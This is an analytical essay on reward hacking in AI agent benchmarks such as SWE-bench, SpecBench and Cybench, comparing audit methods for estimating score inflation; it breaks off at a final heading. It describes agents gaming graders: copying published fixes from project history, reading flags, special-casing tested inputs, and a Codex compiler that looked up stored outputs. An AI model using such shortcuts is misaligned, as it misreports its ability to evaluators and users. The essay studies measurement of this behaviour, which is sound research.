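# How reward hacking inflates AI agent benchmark scores: what re-scoring audits find across task types

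## How an agent benchmark gives a score, and how the score can be earned without the skill

An agent benchmark is a set of automatically scored tasks that an AI model works on over many steps, using tools such as a code editor, a command line or a web browser. Developers quote the scores when they release a model, and users and independent evaluators use them to compare models and track what they can do. All of them take a higher score to mean more skill, but this doesn't hold when an agent earns the score in a way that doesn't require the skill. Researchers call this reward hacking. Since late 2025, several groups have reviewed finished runs, or repeated them under tighter conditions, to find out how much of the reported scores came from reward hacking.

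### One bug, from report to score

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the best-known benchmark for code repair, has 2,294 tasks taken from the public history of 12 Python projects. Each task is based on a bug report or feature request (an "issue") that a programmer had already resolved with a code change that came with new tests. The model gets the project as it was before that change and has to resolve the issue itself. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers had screened for fairness, and gives the following example of a good one.

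Sympy is a Python library for symbolic algebra, and its function `kernS` turns a typed formula into a mathematical expression. According to the issue, `kernS` crashes on the formula `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code reads the variable `kern` before giving it a value. The agent gets this short report and a copy of the project. Projects in the benchmark average about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, while the original programmers' fixes changed about 33 lines on average, so much of the work is finding which code to change.

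The harness is the software that runs the agent on the task. It sets the agent's tools, files, network access, instructions and limits. *SWE-agent* (2024), an early harness for this kind of work, supplies a file viewer, an editor and a search function. With tools like these, an agent might search for `kernS`, reproduce the crash, find the path through the function that never assigns `kern`, correct it and try the formula again. The trace is the stored record of these steps. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on a smaller version of the benchmark ranged from 2.7% to 28.3%, depending on the harness.

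The agent finishes by submitting a patch, a list of lines to remove and lines to add. A grader is whatever turns the agent's final result into a score. Here it is a program that applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the agent has not seen. Tests in the first group failed before the original fix and passed after it. For `kernS`, the decisive line checks that the function returns the right expression for `(2*x)/(x-1)`. Tests in the second group passed both before and after the fix, and are there to catch damage elsewhere in the project. The patch has to pass every test in both groups, so a partial fix counts the same as no fix (*Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, 2026). The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks resolved. In 2023 the best model resolved 1.96% of the full set; by February 2026 the top score on the Verified subset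 was 80.9%.

Other kinds of task need other graders:

- In many security challenges the agent has to extract a secret string, the "flag", from a vulnerable system, and the grader compares the string it submits with the right one.
- For a web task the grader checks the state of a page at the end (is the right item in the basket?) or compares the agent's answer with a stored one.
- An open science question usually comes with a rubric, a list of points that a good answer contains, and a judging model awards credit against it.
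- A machine-learning task ends in a metric, for instance the accuracy of the model that the agent has trained.

As described, none of these graders checks how the agent reached its result. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) criticizes a range of recent agent benchmarks for giving each run a single score based on its final result and leaving the trace unscored.

### What counts as reward hacking

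The term "reward hacking" predates agent benchmarks. It comes from reinforcement learning, the training method in which a model receives a numerical reward for good outcomes. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses it for cases where an agent discovers an effective but unintended way to obtain that reward. In a benchmark, the score takes the place of the reward. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman defined "evaluation cheating" for this setting in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, published by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models. A model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators implemented it, "solving the task in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement". Other auditors mostly call this reward hacking, and the particular route an agent takes is called a shortcut.

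This definition doesn't require the agent to have broken a rule or known it was doing something wrong. In a longer write-up on the website of NIST, the standards agency it belongs to, CAISI explains that it does not try to settle whether a model understood that its solution was unwelcome. CAISI looks instead at whether the solution goes against the evaluator's intent, because a score earned that way no longer measures what people think it measures. By the same logic, a failed attempt leaves the measurement intact. CAISI found many failed attempts, such as agents guessing at flags or rewriting test files that the grader then restored. Attempts were much more common than successes, and confirmed successes made up less than 5% of runs on every benchmark CAISI listed.

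CAISI sorts the successes into two categories. In the first, solution contamination (looked-up answers), the agent finds a solution during the run, on the web or in leftover files, instead of working it out. For example, an agent with the `kernS` task could use Python's package installer to download the current release of Sympy, open the repaired function and copy the lines into its patch. In the second, grader gaming, the agent satisfies a grader that is faulty or that it can access, without doing the task. For example, an agent could add a line at the top of `kernS` that returns the expected expression when the input is exactly `(2*x)/(x-1)`. It could do this without seeing the test, because the bug report contains the formula that the test will use. The test would pass, but other formulas of the same shape would still crash.

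*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) divides the soundness of a benchmark into task validity and outcome validity. Task validity holds when success at the task goes together with the target capability, and outcome validity holds when the grader reports success exactly when the agent has succeeded. The copied fix is a failure of task validity, because it repairs Sympy and the grader is right to pass it, but it doesn't show that the agent has the skill. The special-cased formula is a failure of outcome validity, because the grader is wrong to pass it. More thorough tests would catch the special case, but no test of the patch alone can catch the copied fix, since that patch is correct.

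The categories are sometimes hard to tell apart. *AI Finds A Way* makes its own distinction, between flawed reward signals and environments with too few constraints, and acknowledges that it is fuzzy. In one of CAISI's cases, an agent was supposed to make a server hang by exploiting a specific known flaw, but it instead flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding. The fault could lie with the grader, which accepted an unresponsive server whatever the cause, or with the environment, which allowed the flood to succeed. CAISI classifies the case as grader gaming.

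### Memory, unfinished work and faulty graders

A model can also know the answer before the run begins. Public code is common training material, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that models from three companies, including OpenAI, could reproduce the original fix or verbatim details of the problem statement for certain tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark partly for this reason. Memorised answers can inflate a score just as looked-up ones do, but the agent need not take any step that an evaluator could block, and an auditor may find nothing in the trace. Blocking web access does not prevent a model from using memorised answers. Tasks written after the model was trained do, but NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations* notes that an agent can look up answers even to a benchmark newer than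 the model. Audits of reward hacking tend to exclude memorised answers. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, a preprint from Tencent and two universities, label answers that a model recalled without using any tool as out of scope.

An agent can pass the tests without cheating and still write a patch that a project would reject. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written patches as if deciding whether to accept them. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected the original human fixes (they accepted only 68% of those). Some of the rejected patches had poor style, some broke other code, and some did not solve the problem. Most of this gap between test scores and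 usefulness need not involve shortcuts. An agent that diagnoses a bug correctly but misses an edge case has used the skill being tested, though not well enough. METR sorted the rejections by reason, not by how the agent produced the patch, so its figure does not measure the rate of reward hacking.

*SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for long programming projects, defines reward hacking more broadly than CAISI does. It measures reward hacking as the gap between an agent's results on tests it can run while it works and its results on tests it never sees. That gap can come from deliberate special-casing or from code that handles each feature separately but breaks when features interact. Numbers produced under the two definitions are therefore not interchangeable.

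Finally, a score can be wrong because of a fault in the grader rather than anything the agent did. Often the score is too low. OpenAI had engineers review 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve, and found serious faults in the tests or problem descriptions of 59.4% of them. The share for the whole benchmark is presumably lower, because the review covered problems that models tended to fail. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the problem description, so a working fix that uses another name fails. The score can also be too high. Shao and colleagues describe a grader that gave full credit to an empty submission. That score is as misleading as one produced by a shortcut, but the agent didn't cause it, and the repair has to start with the grader.

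### When looking it up breaks no rule

The definition is hardest to apply when an agent's instructions allow it to use the web. An agent given the `kernS` bug could search for the error message, find the fix that Sympy published long ago and submit it. The patch would be correct, and a programmer who hit the same crash at work should search for it too.

This is still reward hacking under CAISI's definition, because the task is meant to show whether an agent can fix new bugs, which have no published fix to find. The `kernS` bug has already been fixed, and old bugs like it are used because they come with tests. NIST argues that an agent working on live software cannot look up how somebody else solved the problem, so a run in which it can do so fails to predict how it will perform. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, published by Cursor, which sells a coding agent,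 considers every test suite built from bugs with later fixes especially vulnerable because those fixes can be found. Copying also distorts rankings, since an agent that works out its own fixes, and sometimes fails, can rank below one that copies.

Search is a skill too, and web access is a normal condition of work. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that some tasks need the open internet, and lists legitimate uses that CAISI saw in its own runs: agents installed software packages, read documentation and, in cryptography challenges, consulted an online database of factored numbers. A usable test for whether a source is legitimate is whether it would also exist for a new problem of the same kind, as documentation would but the published fix would not.

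Shao and colleagues argue that ordinary search or file access can follow the rules and still invalidate a score, depending on the capability the benchmark claims to test. On a benchmark of web research, finding the right page is the skill being tested. The `kernS` run would be a fair success if SWE-bench claimed only to measure how often an agent can get a known bug fixed by any permitted means, but the run does not support the benchmark's claim about repair. Shao and colleagues would call the open web an exposure here, meaning a condition of the benchmark that puts a shortcut within the agent's reach. The resulting score inflation is the reported score minus what the same agent would get without shortcuts.

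This depends heavily on the evaluator's intent, which is often unwritten. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access so that agents could install the software they needed, while other evaluators ran it without. NIST reports that CAISI discovered the difference by reading traces the others had posted, rather than from a clear recommendation in the benchmark's documentation. CAISI then moved its coding evaluations fully offline. For security tasks, it allowed package installation and access to a list of approved sites. It also rewrote its instructions, which had never told agents that they could not search the web for the flags.

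## Score inflation and four ways to measure it

Score inflation is a difference between two scores, and an ordinary benchmark run produces only one of them. Shao and colleagues write it as

G = S(exploit) − S(intended)

S(exploit) is the score an agent earned through a shortcut, and S(intended) is the score it would earn on the same task without that shortcut. S(intended) is usually counterfactual because nobody has done that run.

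HackDetect, the audit method that Shao and colleagues propose, uses a language model to judge from the trace whether a shortcut earned the score, but not to estimate G. It calculates G only when there is a recorded score to subtract, which can come from a rerun after a repair, a test that removes the shortcut, a comparison that the benchmark's developers published, or matched runs in which the agent never had the answer. Without such a score, HackDetect reports the shortcut but not the size of the inflation.

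In one of their own test cases, a causal-discovery task, an agent gets data on several variables and has to work out which ones influence which. The program that generated the data happened to put every cause in an earlier column than its effects. A method that considered only earlier variables as possible causes raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639. G is the difference, 0.621, so nearly all of the higher score came from the column order.

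### Three conditions

Shao and colleagues describe score inflation as the end of a chain, "Expose → Exploit → Mislead". A shortcut raises the score only if the agent can reach it, the agent uses it, and the grader gives credit for the result.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shortcut in one task from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder code-repair benchmark published by Scale AI, which also produced the study. The task asked for a new function in Ansible, a tool for managing servers, but its copy of the project still contained the later version history. Claude Opus 4.7 searched that history, found the change in which Ansible's programmers had added the function, printed it and copied it. Luo and colleagues then removed the later history and replayed the agent's command, which now returned an error. New runs passed with code that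 the agents had written themselves.

An agent can also leave an available shortcut unused. One task in AutoLab, a benchmark of long research and engineering tasks, asks for a fast program that joins two tables of data. The developers had left the expected number of matches and a checksum in a folder that the agent could read, so a program could have returned those values instantly. The agent that Shao and colleagues audited wrote a real join and never opened the folder, so they kept its score. They also keep the score when an agent opens a hidden file but its submission uses nothing from that file.

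An attempt to cheat doesn't raise an agent's score if the agent still fails the task. In *Every Model Cheats*, a study from the security company Dreadnode, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models on 23 challenges from Cybench, a collection of security puzzles with published solutions. With no instruction against cheating, they found attempts in 167 of 506 runs. In 89 of those 167 runs, the agent failed or ran out of time.

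The chain covers only inflation that an agent causes, so the empty submission that received full marks falls outside it.

Even when all three conditions hold, the benchmark score may not be inflated. An agent can pass by looking up an answer that it would otherwise have worked out. Counting shortcuts is therefore not enough to measure inflation.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks once each and passes 80. It worked out 40 of the answers itself and looked up the other 40, but it could have solved 28 of the tasks it looked up unaided. An auditor wouldn't know this last number, but we can use it to check how accurate each method is.

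Let h be the share of all runs that the agent passed honestly, and u the share that it passed by a shortcut. Both are 0.40 here, and the reported score is h + u = 0.80. Now take the shortcut away. The honest passes are still passes and the failures are still failures. Of the shortcut passes, only a fraction q survives, namely those tasks that the agent would have passed anyway. Here q is 28/40, or 0.70. The intended score is

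h + u × q = 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.68

and subtracting it from the reported score gives

inflation = (h + u) − (h + u × q) = u × (1 − q) = 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12

The agent's score is inflated by 12 points, although half of its passes were looked up.

The formula also relates inflation on a whole benchmark to the G of a single case. On a pass/fail task, G is 1 if the agent would have failed without the shortcut and 0 if it would have passed. The average G over the shortcut passes is 1 − q, so inflation on the benchmark is that average multiplied by u. Shao and colleagues' headline result, gaps of 0.45 to 1.00 across five cases, applies only where a shortcut was involved. If few runs on a benchmark use a shortcut, its scores could be only slightly inflated even with a gap of 1.00 in each of those runs.

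Inflation can never be larger than u, but it can be much smaller, so a high rate of hacking can go with a small drop in the score. If the agent in the example could have solved 38 of the 40 tasks on its own, its score would fall by only 2 points. An agent may look something up even when it could solve the task itself, because searching is less work.

Cursor's figures for Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, at the model's maximum effort setting, are a real example of this. Jain reports that 63% of the model's successful runs had retrieved the known fix, yet its score fell only from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor closed off the project history and most of the internet. Multiplying 0.871 by 0.63 gives a u of about 0.55. The 14.1-point drop is about a quarter of that, so q is about 0.74, which suggests that the model could have fixed about three quarters of the bugs whose fixes it copied. This estimate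 is rough because it assumes that Cursor's restrictions only removed the copied fixes.

On other tasks q can be close to zero. Luo and colleagues describe one in which the agent has to reconstruct the joints of an industrial robot from 3D files of its parts. Three models passed by downloading an existing description of the robot. After Luo and colleagues blocked network access, each model made three new attempts, and only one of the nine succeeded.

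### What the four methods assume

Auditors have four main ways of correcting a score, and each one puts a different value on q. In the example they give the following results:

| Method | Corrected score | Implied inflation | Value given to q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading the same output again with held-out tests | 80% | 0 points | 1 |
| Disqualification | 40% | 40 points | 0 |
| Discarding the shortcut passes | 66.7% | 13.3 points | 0.667, the pass rate on the other runs |
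| Sealed rerun | 68% | 12 points | 0.70, measured |

**Grading the output again.** The auditor keeps the agent's submission and changes the grader, either by adding held-out tests, which the agent never saw, or by repairing a fault. This takes little compute because nobody has to run the agent again. It assumes that shortcuts produce worse outputs, which is not true when the agent copies a correct fix. All 40 looked-up answers still get credit, so the measured inflation is zero.

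A corrected score can also understate what the agent can do. Suppose the agent had special-cased the visible tests in those 40 tasks instead of looking up answers. All 40 submissions would fail good held-out tests, and the corrected score would be 40%, even though the agent could have solved 28 of those tasks. That score is accurate for the submitted code, but it doesn't show what the agent would have written if special-casing hadn't worked.

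The tests an auditor adds may also be faulty. When OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, human reviewers judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. One common fault was overly strict tests, like those in the `get_annotation` problem. An auditor who adds overly strict tests will see scores drop even if the agent took no shortcuts.

**Disqualification.** The auditor reads the traces and counts every pass that used a shortcut as a failure, keeping the total number of runs the same. The 40 looked-up answers become failures and the score is 40%. This assumes that the agent would have failed all of those tasks without the shortcut. If the auditor has identified the shortcuts correctly, the result is a lower bound on the intended score and gives an upper bound on the inflation. Any shortcuts the auditor misses still count as passes, which raises the corrected score.

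Kouremetis and colleagues use this method. On average, their models passed 41.5% of the challenges, but only 26.1% without any sign of cheating. They call the second figure the solve rate, recommend reporting it as standard practice, and attribute the whole 15-point gap to cheating. That is a fair description of how the models passed, but the solve rate probably understates what they can do. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 challenges, 8 of them cleanly. When they added an instruction not to search for the solution or read the flag from the test system, the same model passed 20, all cleanly. It failed only three challenges, so it must have solved at least 8 of the 11 on which it had cheated before. The average solve rate across all models also rose, from 26.1% to 36.0%.

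Their rule also removes credit for a pass if the trace contains any sign of cheating, so a model that searched for a solution, found nothing useful and then solved the challenge itself would count as having cheated.

The same arithmetic can give extreme results when a model has memorised a test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) applies it to base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as assistants or agents. It gives zero credit for every question that a model appears to have seen in training. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base drops from 100 to 3.66. The original score is worthless as evidence of programming skill, but the new one doesn't show that the model would fail 96% of fresh exercises, because for most of the exercises we don't know whether it could have solved them without having seen them.

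**Discarding runs.** The auditor can treat the true outcomes of the affected runs as unknown, drop those runs and score the rest. In the example, 60 runs remain and the agent passed 40 of them, which gives 66.7%. The corrected score is h / (1 − u), which matches the earlier formula for the intended score if q equals the pass rate on the remaining runs. Discarding therefore assumes that the tasks with shortcuts were about as hard for this agent as the other tasks.

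Here that is nearly true (0.667 against 0.70), and the method comes within two points of the right answer. The result is this close because of the numbers I chose, and in a real audit it would be luck.

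## Visible tests and held-out tests in coding tasks

When an auditor re-grades an agent's finished code with new tests and the score drops, how to interpret the drop depends on which tests the agent could run while it worked. An agent with visible tests can revise its code until they all pass, and may end up with code that does little beyond passing them. On SWE-bench, the agent never sees the tests that decide the result, so when a wrong patch passes, it is usually because the tests are weak.

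### SpecBench

*SpecBench*, a preprint by Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI, tests agents on 30 tasks that each require writing a whole program. In the benchmark's reference versions, the smallest program, a parser for the JSON data format, has about 1,500 lines, and the largest, an operating-system kernel, has about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification, starter code with empty functions, and an average of 59 visible tests per task. It writes code, runs these tests and revises the code over a fixed number of steps. The finished program is then graded on held-out tests, which average 93 per task.

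Each visible test checks one feature, while a held-out test typically combines several. In the SQL database task, for instance, separate visible tests check that the program can join two tables, sort rows into groups and filter the groups. A held-out test puts all of this into one query. The specification tells the agent that people will use the program in such combined ways, and the reference version passes both sets of tests. The benchmark's measure of reward hacking is

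Δ = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

and Zhao and colleagues interpret any Δ above zero as hacking.

The researchers tested Codex (with OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex), Claude Code (with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) and the open-source coding agent OpenCode (with models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6). In each of about 2,000 runs, a search program repeatedly called the agent and chose which version of the code it should work on next. The simplest search program, Linear, always continues from the latest version and submits the last one. Autoresearch also revises one version at a time, but keeps whichever has the best visible score. AIDE, which several of the same researchers developed, keeps a tree of versions and extends the most promising branch.

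Visible scores were close to 100% in most settings, and held-out scores were far lower. Claude Code's gap between the two was roughly 43 to 48 points with all three search programs. Codex had its largest gap with Autoresearch and OpenCode had its largest with AIDE, so no search program had the smallest gap for every agent. More steps did not close the gap, and the 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, often widened.

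The gap also grew with the size of the program. At the 90th percentile, it rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of reference code (28 in the abstract). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. But size is a weak predictor of the gap in any single run, since it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

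Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to the number of ways features can interact, which grows much faster than the number of tests. The benchmark's figures suggest that a simpler cause also contributes, because the visible tests check less of the program on larger tasks. Tasks under 10,000 lines average 53 visible tests and tasks over 25,000 lines average 54, although the larger programs are about nine times as long. That is roughly ten visible tests per thousand lines on the short tasks and one on the long tasks. An agent that worked the same way on every task could therefore still show larger gaps on the larger ones.

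### A fake compiler and a disjointed database

The most extreme example comes from a task to write a C compiler. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, a compiler already on the machine, and stored their outputs in a table 2,900 lines long. Its compiler looked up each test program in the table and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out tests.

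Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out tests. AIDE chose the lookup table because it had the higher visible score, so the held-out score of 0% understates what the agent had achieved.

In the SQL database case, the program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out tests. The agent had written separate code for each feature, and each piece worked alone. But a query that joined employees with departments and then grouped them by a department column failed because the grouping code couldn't access the columns added by the join. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the agent working through checks of one feature at a time, not to deliberate hacking. The task has only 11 held-out tests, so a single test moves the score by nine points.

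Inspecting representative programs revealed four kinds of result: genuine solutions, programs with isolated features, programs that missed edge cases, and deliberate exploits. Deliberate exploits were rare, while isolated features and missed edge cases were much more common.

### From a gap to a finding of hacking

If deliberate exploits are rare, it isn't obvious why the gap should count as a measure of reward hacking. The argument in *SpecBench* goes roughly like this:

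1. The held-out tests require nothing beyond what the specification and the visible tests already require.
2. An honest solution therefore passes both sets.
3. The agent's program passes the visible tests and fails many of the held-out tests.
4. So the program is not an honest solution, and the agent has optimised for the visible tests at the expense of the specification.

The test results establish the third step. The claim that the held-out tests add no requirements is mostly plausible, since the reference version passes them all. But that shows only that one program can satisfy every test, and an agent may not be able to reasonably infer each requirement from the visible tests.

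In an appendix experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote, by their account under continuous human supervision. Its development relied on the GCC torture suite, a set of more than 900 C programs for checking compilers, and did not involve SpecBench. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's 46 visible tests for the compiler task and 83.3% of the 299 held-out tests, a gap of 14.5 points. The median gap for agents using AIDE on this task was 55 points.

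The compiler passed over 97% of the tests that combined features in valid programs. Almost all of the gap came from 61 tests of whether a compiler rejects invalid programs, for example one that passes three arguments to a function with two parameters. These error tests make up a fifth of the held-out set, while the visible tests cover features such as arithmetic, pointers and control flow. Zhao and colleagues conclude that reward hacking also occurs in human-guided development, because the torture suite contained only valid programs and the compiler had been fitted to it. I think the result counts against their measure. Nobody had fitted this compiler to SpecBench's visible tests, so the gap cannot come from gaming them. A compiler should reject invalid programs, but this one's frequent failure to do so is an omission rather than reward hacking.

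The weakest step is the claim that an honest solution passes both sets of tests. A complete solution does, but an agent can work honestly and not finish, and unfinished work tends to fail tests that need several features more often than tests that need one. Suppose each feature of a program works 95% of the time, independently of the others. A test of one feature then passes 95% of the time, a test of five features passes about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), and a test of ten features passes about 60% of the time. These are gaps of 18 and 35 points, although the agent has not targeted any test. Real faults are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the effect. An honest agent that fixes every visible failure will widen the gap further, because it removes the faults that the visible tests can detect and leaves the rest.

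The held-out tests are unseen and mostly harder than the visible ones, so a lower score on them could come from either difference. Unseen tests of single features would help separate the two. The lookup-table compiler would fail those tests too, but the SQL program should pass most of them.

In one SpecBench experiment, Zhao and colleagues added tests that combine features to the visible set, in one version about as difficult as the held-out tests, and left the held-out set unchanged. On the SQL task, the gap between visible and held-out scores fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could make the features work together once it had tests that required it. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely moved on several others. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the combinations in those tasks are hard to get right. If so, the gaps there mostly reflect limited ability, and calling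 them "reward hacking" is misleading.

An earlier version of the study, included as an appendix, has a similar weakness. The agents had to speed up 43 kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The visible measure was the speed of the kernel alone, and the held-out measure was the training speed of a whole AI model that used it. In 73.8% of cases the kernel became faster but the training didn't, and the study counted all of these as hacking. Some may have been, but a kernel that takes up 2% of training time can double in speed and save only 1% of the total, which could easily be too small to distinguish from measurement noise.

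### A control without visible tests

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026), a preprint from Microsoft, provides a small control for estimating how much an honest agent would miss if it had no visible tests to aim at. Two coding agents, one using Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, were asked to rebuild an interactive table for web pages. The original used React, a framework for building web pages, and the agents had to deliver a reusable library for a different framework, Angular. They had a working copy of the original, and its behaviour served as the specification. A suite of 222 tests compared the new table with the old one.

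In six runs the agents had no access to the tests, so they could not game them. They passed between 148 and 189 tests and failed 15% to 33%, and Ma and colleagues describe the missing behaviours as "honest gaps". The agents had written their own tests, but these checked small units of code and did not try the table out in a browser. None of the six runs included a page on which to run the suite, so Ma and colleagues wrote the connecting code themselves, and faults in it could have lowered the agents' scores.

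In another 12 runs, the agents could run the suite but saw only the name of each test and whether it had passed. Eleven of these runs scored 221 or 222. In the remaining run, the agent never used the suite and scored 161, within the range of the runs without access.

Some runs with near-perfect scores failed in a different way. A library has to run inside a page before anyone can test its behaviour, so the suite tested a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. In seven of the eleven high-scoring runs, the agent had written at least one major function, such as sorting or row selection, directly into that page, and the library's own version was unused or missing. One submission that scored 221 was a single file of 1,758 lines with no library. Ma and colleagues emptied the unused code and ran the tests again, and the scores did not change.

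They don't call this reward hacking, because the tests were accurate and the agents could not read them. CAISI's broader definition would probably cover it, since a pass without the requested library goes against the evaluator's intent. Held-out tests run on the same page would also pass, so SpecBench's Δ would be close to zero. Eighteen runs on a single task are too few to show how common the behaviour is, but they do show that a large gap between visible and held-out scores isn't proof of gaming, and that some gaming leaves no gap. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, found that some builders fitted the visible cases and some delivered software that looked complete but didn't work.

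A gap of zero is not evidence of good work either. Some agents on SpecBench's C compiler task had a gap of zero because their compilers did not work at all.

Δ measures how far a visible pass rate overstates a program's performance in combined use. This is useful to anyone who plans to accept code because its tests pass, whatever caused the failures. Score inflation is a different quantity, and it can be much smaller. The lookup-table compiler has a Δ of 97 points, but the genuine compiler from the same run passed 53% of the visible tests, so the shortcut raised the visible score by about 44 points, or less if the agent would have improved the genuine version in the remaining steps. Determining whether a gap came from a shortcut requires reading the code or the trace. *SpecBench* reports that in an earlier benchmark, EvilGenie, language-model judges were better than held-out tests at detecting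 hacking.

### Re-grading SWE-bench patches

SWE-bench has a different problem, which is that its tests may accept wrong patches. Programmers wrote the tests to check one particular fix and didn't have to rule out every plausible mistake.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) and *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) audited SWE-bench Verified when leading agents were passing 53% to 62% of its tasks. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a more aggressive successor, covers the top 30 agents at the end of 2025. The maintainer review described earlier comes from *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.

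| Audit | Whose patches | New standard | Passes overturned | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *UTBoost* | 45 agents, December 2024 | Added tests and a repaired grader | 169 patches | 1.4 points for the top agent |
| Wang and colleagues | 3 agents | All of the project's tests, generated tests and manual review | About 11% (estimate) | 6.2 or 6.4 points on average |
| *SWE-ABS* | 30 agents, December 2025 | Added tests | 19.8% | 14.6 points on average |
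| METR | 5 models from 2024 and 2025 | Project maintainers | About half (adjusted) | 24.2 points on average (adjusted) |

These audits apply different standards to different agents, so the table doesn't show that inflation grew over time. *SWE-ABS* compares two sets of tests on the same 11,041 passing patches. The UTBoost tests rejected 105 patches and lowered the average score by 0.70 points, while the new tests rejected 2,184 and lowered it by 14.56 points. The size of the drop therefore depends heavily on how thoroughly an auditor checks for mistakes.

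**Tests that miss part of the problem.** In *UTBoost*, GPT-4o wrote extra tests. Whenever an agent's patch and the original human fix behaved differently on them, two of the researchers checked whether the old tests had been inadequate. One task required Seaborn, a charting library, to fit a curve to two columns of data even when values were missing. An agent from IBM removed the missing values from each column separately, so its patch stopped with an error when only one column had a gap. The patch still passed because the original test used data with gaps in both columns.

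The researchers found 26 Verified tasks with inadequate tests, and the added tests overturned 92 passes on them. Most of the other overturned passes came from a fault in the grader. The program that reads the log to see which tests passed misread results that were spread over two lines. In one Django task, it mistook the comment "Regression for #9362" for a test name. Fixing this program exposed 79 wrongly passed patches on Verified, so nearly half of the correction was unrelated to how thorough the tests were.

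SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original programmers changed for the fix. Wang and colleagues first ran all of each project's test files on the patches that had passed. On average, 7.8% of these patches failed, which lowered the three agents' scores by 4.5 points.

They then used a language model to write tests that would pass with the human fix and fail with the agent's patch, or the reverse. They found such tests for 29.6% of the passing patches. One of these patches was for Sympy, the algebra library from the first section. Under one setting, Sympy's check for imaginary coordinates wrongly rejected a point with ordinary ones. The human fix corrected the check, but the agent's patch turned it off under that setting, so Sympy also accepted imaginary coordinates.

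A patch that behaves differently can still be correct. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the differing patches by hand. They judged 22 to be certainly incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51, so their final estimate depends on how one treats the undecided cases. They count only the certain errors, which gives an inflation of 6.2 points according to the abstract and 6.4 according to the introduction. Rejecting every patch that behaved differently would have lowered the scores by 17.3 points on average.

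*SWE-ABS* used GPT-5 to write tests for code near the fix that the old tests never ran. GPT-5 also wrote wrong versions of the fix that still passed, then added tests to catch them. The new tests overturned at least one pass on 251 of the 500 tasks. The method had a similar effect on a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, where scores fell by an average of 16.46 points, so harder tasks don't necessarily come with better tests.

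The researchers revised or removed added tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because the tests were too closely tied to the human fix. Excluding those tasks reduces the average drop to 11.22 points, so most of the drop does not depend on these corrections. The researchers call the 10.6% of tasks affected a false-negative rate, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that a false-negative rate is the share of valid patches that the tests reject, whereas this figure is the share of tasks with faulty added tests.

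Other recent papers look for missing tests in different ways. *Probe to Generate* (2026) makes small changes to the human fix that alter its behaviour, and looks for altered versions that still pass the original tests. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audits SWE-Gym, a collection of similar tasks for training agents. It counts a passing patch as wrong only if there is a concrete counterexample, and keeps a new test only if the human fix and all patches not labelled wrong pass it. Even so, when two of its authors independently reviewed 15 patches that the audit had counted as wrong, one agreed on 10 and the other on 12.

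### What re-grading does to rankings

In *UTBoost*, the top agent fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and the runner-up from 54.2% to 53.6%, which left them tied for first. Eleven of the 45 agents changed position on SWE-bench Verified, and 18 of 44 did on SWE-bench Lite, a different subset of the benchmark. In *SWE-ABS*, the top agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and into fifth place, while the runner-up took first with 65.4%.

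All 30 agents in *SWE-ABS* changed position, but the overall order stayed broadly the same. The rank correlation with the original leaderboard, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.98 under the UTBoost tests and 0.82 under the SWE-ABS tests. Scores near the top were so close together that even the UTBoost tests, which lowered them by less than a point on average, moved 24 of the 30 agents. A lead of one or two points on the original leaderboard therefore meant very little.

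### Wrong patches and useful patches

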